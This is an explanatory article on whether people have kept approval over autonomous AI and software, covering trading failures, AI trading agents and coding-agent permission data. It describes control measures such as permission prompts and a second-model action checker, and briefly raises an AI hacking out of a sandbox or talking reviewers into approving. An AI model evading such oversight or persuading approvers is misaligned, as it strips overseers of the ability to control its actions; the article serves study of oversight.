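# Failed predictions that people would refuse to let AI systems act on their own

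## What was predicted, and what would count as being wrong

A prediction of refusal is a claim that people would not let artificial intelligence (AI) systems act without human approval, or would take that freedom back when they needed to. Such claims have been part of the debate over AI's dangers for more than sixty years. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener already found the belief behind them common enough to argue against. It has since been held both by people who think the dangers are overblown and by people who work on reducing them. For most of that time, it could be checked against practice in only a few fields, such as trading and aviation. AI systems now run commands, edit files, browse the web and operate other software, and their users have had to decide how much of this to allow.

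An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, notes that the word has no agreed definition. Autonomy is how much an AI system is allowed to do before a person must approve, check or correct it. An agent that could work alone for hours has little autonomy if it must get approval every minute. Anthropic concluded from its own measurements that people give AI models less latitude than the models can handle.

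A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. For example, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, may be about to delete a folder. If its user is in the loop, the agent shows a permission prompt and waits for approval. If the user is on the loop, the agent deletes the folder, and a user who notices may stop it before it deletes the next one. The important difference is that a user who does nothing, whether from trust, boredom or sleep, halts the work in the first case and lets it continue in the second.

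The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes current software work as mainly human "on the loop", meaning that the user assigns a bounded task, defines when it is finished, and stays available to interrupt but otherwise leaves the agent alone. He also describes a reviewer agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that takes over the final approval of actions at the limit of what the working agent is allowed to do. That arrangement has no human in the loop, because an agent gives the approval.

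### Three predictions and the argument they serve

Predictions of refusal take three general forms. The first is that AI systems may propose actions, but a person will decide whether to approve them. The second is that whoever runs a misbehaving system will have a kill switch (any prepared means of stopping a running system at once) and will use it. The third is that people will not let AI build AI, so recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build the next, will never start.

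All of these predictions support the same argument about safety. An AI system with bad goals or poor judgment can do harm only by acting. If every consequential action needs a person's approval, and the person rejects the harmful ones, then the system's goals hardly matter, because the worst it can do is make bad suggestions. The kill switch stops any harmful action the reviewer misses, and the refusal to let AI build AI prevents the system from becoming one whose suggestions no reviewer can judge. Someone who accepts this argument has little reason to worry about how to give a powerful system goals that its makers would endorse, the problem that occupies much of AI safety research.

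Even if most people refused to let AI systems act without approval, as predicted, the argument's conclusion might still lack support, because one careless operator with a dangerous enough system could undo everyone else's caution. People can also stop requiring approval, contrary to the prediction, without any harm resulting.

### Systems that only answer or advise

Some proposals for safer designs also assumed that people would decide whether to act on an AI system's output. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made one in his 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organization that worked on the risks of advanced AI. A discussion post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely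 traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. The program has no stake in which route the user takes and no reason to trick anyone.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating the action A that would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead tells its user what A is, what it would probably bring about, and which other actions would also score well. The two programs may differ only in that last step, and a programmer who can separate the steps can leave out the execution. *Tools versus agents*, a post about the proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans, to kill all humans or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would only print the plans, so safety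 would come from the person who reads them.

He thought such a system was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across the range of human intellectual work.) His main reason was that practically all software to date could run as a tool and usually did.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that self-improvement would force a tool to become an agent. He argued that developers could run a tool through an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a new tool. He conceded more on data collection. A tool might at first only propose what to collect, but its developers could later let it skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. So even his tool proposal allowed people to give up approval gradually.

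The objection most relevant to refusal was that people racing for power would build agents on purpose to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky did not deny this. He replied that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure of it, and that a programmer who did so anyway would be ignoring that wisdom out of "shortsighted greed". He thought the remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. His forecast about designs therefore relied on expecting people to be cautious, and he did not claim that everyone would be.

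His readers disputed this point at once. One commenter in the *Objection 2* discussion listed driverless cars, high-frequency trading, autopilots and guided missiles as areas where speed and capability already favored agency, and concluded that tools would not remain mere tools for long. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that he writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that he would not want such a program to improve itself, and would run any improvements himself, one at a time. The separation of steps that made tool mode look readily available also means that a single added instruction can turn any tool into an agent, unless people choose not to add it.

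People do sometimes refrain from building dangerous technology. When somebody in the same discussion called agent AI inevitable, another commenter replied that nobody, as far as anyone can tell, has built a cobalt bomb. The same commenter granted that a cobalt bomb needs massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent should need only the knowledge of how to make one once computers are powerful enough.

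Another reader raised a difficulty that remains even if everyone sticks to tools. Driving directions are easy to judge, but large, complicated plans are not, and most of a very capable adviser's value would come from plans that people follow without fully understanding them. A person who approves such a plan is by definition in the loop but may control very little.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a similar design, the oracle AI, which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It promised less than Karnofsky did, warning that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges, and much of it analyses and criticizes ways of controlling an oracle. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different because he saw an oracle as a boxed agent with its own goals, and a tool has none. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute still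 classed tools as oracles in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". This dispute matters little to the question of refusal, because the output of either design reaches the world only through a person. That protection lasts only while builders stop at that design and people read the answers carefully.

### Those who expected the opposite

In 1960 Wiener attacked the belief that a machine must remain subject to the people who made it, with its operation "at any time open to human interference". He wanted the public to reject this attitude entirely, because a machine may finish its task long before anybody understands how it did so, and human criticism, though always possible in theory, then comes too late to matter. With a machine that outpaces its operators, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The power to stop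 a machine is useless to an operator who lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from his limbs about his position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory owner who runs the factory for maximum output and may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

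In Wiener's account, nobody gives up control willingly, and the operator keeps the switch and would gladly use it. His argument therefore challenges the prediction about unplugging in particular, and showing that many systems have kill switches would not answer it. Wiener did make one forecast about delegation. He thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. He warned that they would have to learn from war games, and that a machine that learned to win by the rules of a game might win on points at the cost of national survival.

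The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), did expect people to give up control, and by choice. The essay takes on the proposal that AI systems should only compute while humans approve and carry out all actions, and the first argument against it is economic. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one step of a process helps only to the extent that the step takes up the time. If human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

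1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. Gwern's case is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. With *h* = 0.5, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast, which in that business is a crippling handicap.

The pressure to remove approval also rises as agents get faster. Suppose an agent needs ninety seconds to prepare an action and its user needs ten seconds to approve it. Dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If a later agent prepares the same action in nine seconds, the ten seconds of approval take up more than half the time. By the same formula, the pressure should be weak where approval is quick compared with the rest of the work, because a firm gains little speed by removing it.

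Gwern added that human reviewers may stop contributing anything. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players gradually handed more of the game to the program, and from about 2007 wins increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including misclicks. Also, the more people trust and rely on a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

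The essay also argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by declining to act, so with enough data to learn when to hold back, it should match the tool where actions do not help and beat it where they do. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned first by predicting the moves of human players and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. This is a good case for training AI systems by trial and error, but a weaker case against requiring human approval. Many of the actions that Gwern lists, such as choosing which data to learn from or how long to keep computing, happen inside the system or during its training. An agent trained this way could still wait for human approval before acting outside the system, so the case against keeping a human in the loop rests mainly on the economic argument.

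Gwern acknowledged that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". By contrast, Gwern summarizes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

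Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, brought the argument from competition to a wider public. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024, they and their colleagues wrote that AI systems will not need to plot for influence if people hand it over freely. They argued that as agents become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries "might be forced" to deploy them widely and cut back on expensive human checks of their decisions, or lose to rivals who do.

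*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure as a gap between two growth rates. The work that agents do grows in proportion to computing power, while the capacity to check it grows more slowly, because human attention is scarce and the tools and experience for checking take time to build. If *L*ₐ is the amount of work agents do and *s*ᵥ is the share people can verify, the unchecked amount is (1 − *s*ᵥ)*L*ₐ. For example, if a firm can check 1,000 decisions a day and its agents go from making 2,000 a day to 20,000, the share it verifies falls from 50% to 5% and the number left unchecked rises from 1,000 to 19,000. The share of decisions that humans approve can shrink in this way without anyone arguing against human approval. But someone still has to let the unchecked decisions go ahead, and the prediction was that people would refuse to do so.

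### What kind of statement can fail

Karnofsky's "default picture" and Gwern's expectation that people will prefer agents are both forecasts, so events can prove them wrong. Karnofsky also claims that tool mode is possible, and that claim would hold even if people handed every task to agents tomorrow, since they could have built tools instead. Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI, so present-day agents count against it only as a sign of the direction in which builders and users are moving.

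A recommendation is about what people should do, so people don't refute it by ignoring it. Bengio and colleagues urged governments to be prepared to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in key roles in society, and to halt their development if worrying capabilities appeared. It would be wrong to count this as a prediction that governments would do so, because the paper complained that they were not ready to. Some writers both recommend and predict. Timothy B. Lee's essay *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, on the site Understanding AI, recommends not ceding much power to agents and also forecasts that people will keep reviewing high-stakes decisions, and only the forecast can be refuted.

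Jokes should be judged less strictly than serious predictions. Gwern repeats an old one in which a man and a dog run the factory of the future, and the dog is there to keep the man away from the controls. Nobody would test that as a literal forecast. Similarly, a joke about pulling the plug may show what its teller assumes, but it commits the teller to very little. Remarks by public figures, such as Barack Obama's and Neil deGrasse Tyson's on unplugging or Mustafa Suleyman's on self-improvement, need to be sorted by how much they commit the speaker to before anyone scores them.

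A conditional claim is wrong only if its condition holds and the predicted consequence does not follow. Bengio and colleagues made their claim about human verification conditional on agents becoming faster and more cost-effective than human workers, and even then said only that the consequence "might" follow. A hospital that kept all its reviewers would count against the claim only if it had faced rivals that dropped theirs, and because of the "might", even that would not refute it. People who foresaw the loss of human control hedged a good deal, which makes their warnings harder to prove wrong but also earns them less credit for coming true than flat warnings would.

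Some forecasts have also had little chance to fail. The prediction that people will unplug a misbehaving system is tested only when a system misbehaves and someone who could stop it finds out. Whether people will refuse to let AI build AI can't be tested until AI systems can do some of the building. Because these general predictions have no dates, a case in which people still insist on approval shows at most that the prediction has held so far.

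### The test

One exception is enough to refute a prediction that nobody would ever let an AI system act alone, so refuting it teaches very little. It is more useful to ask how far practice has moved from what the prediction implied, and five questions help answer that.

| Question | Weak evidence against a prediction of refusal | Strong evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the autonomy, and how many did so? | A few enthusiasts or one research team | Most users of a common product, or organizations with much to lose |
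| What did the grant cover? | Single actions of a harmless kind | Whole tasks, or the deployment of a system in regular service |
| Was it the default or a choice? | A setting that users never noticed | A setting that users switched on against a cautious default |
| How costly were the possible errors? | A bad draft that someone can throw away | Large losses of money, security breaches, deaths |
| Could people take it back? | Yes, quickly, and they did when they had reason to | No, or only too late or at a price that nobody would pay |

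A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* imagined the year 2080, when a student with $200 worth of computing could build an AGI agent in a week, and asked whether anyone would be comfortable relying on a "gentleman's agreement" not to. One such student would be an outlier in a prediction about what people in general will do, but could be enough to undermine the safety argument that relies on it, which is that badly behaved AI can do little harm because people keep control.

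It is easy to misjudge how much someone has allowed an AI system to do, because broad permission includes many specific permissions that nobody gives separately. A user who lets an agent read files without asking has made one small decision, but a user who hands over a whole task has also allowed every step the agent may find useful, most of which the user never considered. An organization that deploys a system makes that broader decision for every task the system will receive. People can also keep formally approving actions without really reviewing them. Gwern pointed to indications that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. When a person signs everything, or has no time to read what he is signing, his approval is weak evidence for the prediction that people will approve what AI does.

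Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires users to approve each action by default. Users can turn on auto-approve, which lets actions go ahead without permission prompts, and Anthropic noted that part of the move towards greater autonomy may reflect users configuring the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Because users have to change the default, their use of auto-approve is fairly direct evidence about them. If Anthropic had shipped the product with approval switched off, the same behaviour would mostly be evidence about the company.

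How serious an error would be matters most of the five, because the predictions were about consequential actions, not tasks like renaming holiday photographs. A single case in which a careful institution let a system act alone with lives or large sums at stake therefore outweighs many cases in which an error would have wasted a minute of someone's time.

Which prediction a case tests depends on whether people can take autonomy back. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's study, reports that experienced users let the agent work for long stretches without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. These users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." The prediction that people would approve each step has failed for them, but the prediction that people would step in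 when something looks wrong has so far held up, at least for the problems they notice. Wiener's doubt was about problems that people notice too late, and a higher rate of interruption cannot settle it.

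## Trading programs that act without approval

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. By then, trading firms had been letting programs buy and sell without approval for years. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*, reported that 88% of futures and options trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) was electronic. So was all trading in its E-Mini S&P 500 contract, whose value follows an index of large US companies. Gensler chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

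These figures don't show how many orders lacked human approval, because a person at a keyboard can also place an electronic order. But Gensler also told the senators that algorithmic strategies "often are executed without human intervention". Most of these programs followed rules their owners had chosen in advance, and few people would call them AI today. They are better evidence about whether people will give up approval when large sums are at stake than about whether people will trust a machine's judgment.

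### How an order reaches the market

A large investor such as a pension fund sets up a trade from a drop-down menu on its broker's system. In Gensler's example, the investor picks an algorithm, the period over which it should trade, the largest share of total trading volume that its orders may make up, and how much of the order other traders can see. The investor clicks "OK" to approve this plan. The program then divides the trade into many small orders and sends them to the exchange without a person approving any of them.

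Market makers don't approve individual orders. They offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and they earn the difference over many trades. Gensler said they tend to design their own algorithms, which often get orders into the market within microseconds. An offer based on a price even two seconds old can lose money, so a market maker who stopped to approve each offer would often approve one that was already out of date. The number of orders makes approval just as impractical. At one point on 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade at very high speed, traded more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts in 14 seconds, or about 1,900 a second.

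Software checks the orders instead. The exchanges Gensler described automatically reject any order priced outside a reasonable range or larger than a maximum size. CME also has a safeguard called stop logic for stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When CME's software detects that such a cascade could move the price too far, it pauses trading for five to ten seconds.

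The price and size checks apply to each order separately, so a program that sends a million orders by mistake can pass every check if each order has an ordinary price and size.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated together and reported their conclusions in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary.

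Worries about European debt had already pushed the market down that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The investigators noted that the group could have hired an intermediary, entered the orders by hand or used an algorithm, and that every such customer must choose "how much human judgment is involved while executing a trade". The group had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using both manual trading and algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

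This time the group used a single algorithm that considered only volume. If *V* is the number of contracts that the whole market traded in the previous minute, the program aimed to sell at a rate of

0.09 × *V*

contracts a minute, whatever the price and however quickly the sale went. Gensler explained why a trader might consider such a rule cautious. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of it should hardly move the price.

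On 6 May, high-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts the program sold, then sold many of them to avoid holding too many, and were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves. For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then resell the same contracts to each other until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

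The E-Mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 and by another 1.7% in the next fifteen seconds or so. At 2:45:28 CME's stop logic paused trading for five seconds, without any official having to decide to halt the market. Five seconds would hardly have been enough for an official to find out what was happening. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund group's program kept selling until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause.

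In the stock market, people took back control, with mixed results. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before restarting them. Some firms then offered to buy and sell fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others returned to manual trading but could keep up with only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier prices.

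Each firm that stopped its trading programs acted much as someone predicting refusal would have expected. But the market had come to depend on those programs, and people could not replace them at short notice.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its own system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the resulting case, traces the failure to SMARS, an automated router that filled each customer's order by sending out smaller ones. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

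Knight was preparing SMARS for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight had moved that counter to another part of the SMARS code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

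Knight installed the new code in stages in the last days of July 2012. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, customer orders carrying the reused flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders had been filled.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

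From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not linked to any system that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

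Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's staff were on the loop, in that they were at work, saw that something was wrong, and had every reason to stop it. The prediction that people will stop a misbehaving system was technically correct, since the orders did end, but the staff's willingness to stop the system did little good until they understood what to stop. Wiener had a similar worry about operators who lack the information to use their switch. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, which took effect when losses passed a limit, but nothing comparable for SMARS.

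Knight had not become much more careful after an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized the firm for making changes meant to prevent only "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

### Limits instead of approvals

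Neither failure led regulators to bring back human approval of each order. After the regulators' preliminary report in May 2010, the SEC announced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, for every stock in the S&P 500. In November 2010 it adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

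Under this rule, people decide on the limits, and software applies them to every order before it leaves the firm. Knight violated the rule because its limits were missing or unable to stop any orders. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

In its Knight order, the SEC also faulted the firm for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and for giving technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to other brokers, lists controls to halt a malfunctioning system among the lessons of the case. A firm could meet the SEC's expectation of a kill switch with software that shuts itself down without waiting for a person to decide.

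The SEC wanted more human review of changes to the software. It found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode. A second technician would have had to inspect only eight servers, far fewer than the 4 million trades that someone approving Knight's trading that morning would have had to review.

One older safeguard temporarily returned trading to people. Gensler described "speed bumps" at the New York Stock Exchange that replaced automated trading in a stock with a manual auction, but only after a large price move. These went off unusually often in the half hour before the Flash Crash.

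Trading is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that people would insist on approving any action with serious consequences. Careful institutions deliberately gave up approval, and neither they nor their regulators restored it after losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Trading is weaker evidence about actions that nobody can undo, because the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades of 6 May that same evening, and the main indices closed only about 3% below the previous day's level.

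### Language models with money to spend

Older trading programs followed rules that a person had chosen. An agent built on a large language model can decide for itself what to buy and when, sometimes from a sentence or two of instructions, so the person who gives it money leaves far more decisions to it.

On 18 October 2025, the research firm Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a public contest in which AI models traded without human approval of their orders. Nof1's own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, says it gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in real markets, with the same prompt and only numerical market data. The models traded cryptocurrency for 17 days. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, gained 22.3%, and DeepSeek's model also made a profit, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.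 The four American models lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 62%.

Nof1 held another round that ended in early December. A version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, won this time, and ForkLog (2025) reported an average gain of 12% across four competitions. Nof1 had found that small changes to the prompt could alter how the models traded, so a couple of weeks' results are weak evidence of which model trades best. They are also weak evidence of whether people would refuse to let AI systems act on their own, because a research firm was risking $60,000 on an experiment.

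Brokers' decisions in 2026 are better evidence because they affected ordinary customers. On 27 May Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage popular with individual investors, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

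Whether a person confirms each order depends on what the customer tells the agent. Robinhood said agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". Its support page, *Agentic Trading overview*, warns that an agent told to act without asking "can place trades without your confirmation". The customer is responsible for those trades. Robinhood also says that it doesn't supervise or monitor these outside agents, and that their trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

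In late September, Robinhood began offering agents of its own to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the user chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and told it in plain English what to do, such as buy $200 of Ford stock. Users can limit how much the agent trades at a time.

Sources differ on whether the agent needs customers' approval by default. Roberts describes confirming each trade as an option users can choose, while Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approvals as "turned on by default". If the product page is right, customers who let the agent trade alone have switched off a safeguard, which is stronger evidence against the predictions than leaving a default setting unchanged.

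Robinhood is also promoting agents that trade while their owners sleep. Roberts quotes its description of a "continuous overnight strategy", although the product page lists continuous trading as still to come. A sleeping customer cannot approve trades or supervise the agent, but Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for monitoring their positions and checking that the agent works as they intended.

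Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service in June 2026 that connects assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to customers' accounts. The assistants can trade and make payments within limits that the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital also lets AI assistants analyse portfolios and initiate trades, though the customer might still have to give final confirmation.

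Along with its trading service, Robinhood introduced a virtual credit card that an agent can use to buy things for a customer, such as a pair of sneakers once the price drops below $300. The customer sets a spending limit, and the agent can buy without approval unless the customer opts in to approving every purchase. Without approvals, the agent can waste up to the full limit before the customer has to make another decision.

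When Robinhood launched its service, OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT tools for analysing users' finances, but these could not yet trade or move money, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The same article reports that FINRA's 2026 supervisory report named agents acting without human approval as a risk. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where human oversight is needed, which leaves brokers some room to decide that a given trade needs no approval. By July, lawmakers were also questioning the SEC about the safety of trading by AI agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

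Most Robinhood customers have not opened an agent account. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July and were largely experimenting with them, some mainly for research. By late September the number had passed 150,000, about half a percent of all customers. Roberts also reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those were all trades from these accounts, each account would average about 200 a day, far more than most owners would want to approve one by one.

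## Approving each action of a coding agent

Developers who use coding agents face much the same choice as Robinhood's customers, but the agent acts on their files and computers instead of their money. In a 2025 essay published on Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee made one of the more careful predictions that people will stay in charge of such agents. He was replying to a warning by Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues that competition could erode human checks. Lee proposed that agents do routine work while people make the larger decisions and supervise the agents much as they supervise employees. He expected that some organizations would supervise them badly and that some harm would result.

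Lee had tried Claude Code while working on an earlier article. It asked for his permission before running commands that might do damage, but he often didn't understand what a command would do or why the agent was trying to run it. He soon got tired of approving commands and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. He admitted that he faced the dilemma Bengio and Hinton had described, since the agent was not much use to him if he had to approve its commands constantly but could do more damage if he gave it more freedom.

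Lee suggested having people check the agent's work later instead of approving each action. Claude Code could open only the files in the folder where it was working, so Lee thought it fairly safe to let it read and edit them without asking. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules ran each agent in the cloud on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer from which it could not affect anything else. Companies similarly limit employees by giving them keys only to their own offices. Lee thought limits would be easier to enforce on agents, because a company can create a new copy of the agent for each task and give it only what the task requires. When the agent finishes, an experienced developer reviews the code before the company uses it.

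Lee's prediction therefore allows an agent to take thousands of actions that nobody approved, as long as those actions can't reach anything important and a person checks the result. One reader objected that a sandbox (a closed-off environment of this kind) only holds a system that can't hack its way out, and that human approval only works if the system can't talk people into approving. Lee had written that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader thought Lee's argument depended on that.

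### From permission prompts to auto mode

An allow-rule gives standing approval to a certain kind of command, so the user sees fewer permission prompts. Users can write one in a settings file or create one by clicking "don't ask again" when a prompt appears. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" allows more than it appears to, because programs written in Python can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as practically equivalent to allowing any command.

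In Claude Code, auto-approve goes by the name "bypass permissions" mode. It removes every prompt, though the user can still watch and interrupt.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Everything else goes ahead. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Narrow allow-rules still let a command skip the check, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code. Anthropic designed the second model never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

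Auto mode keeps the approval step, but a machine reviews the actions and refers only some decisions to a person.

### What users did with the prompts

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users turned off approval prompts, which were still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

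Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested that users were slowly coming to trust the agent. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the beginning, so part of the rise may reflect differences between heavy and light users.

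New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic took this difference as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the difference, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

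Most of these interruptions probably had little to do with danger. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers gave similar reasons in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. In that survey, 65% said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These people supervise their agents mainly to get the work done properly, so they may miss a harmful command that has no visible effect on the work.

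Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving each step as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

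By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had given up much of their control over individual commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed all shell commands and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.

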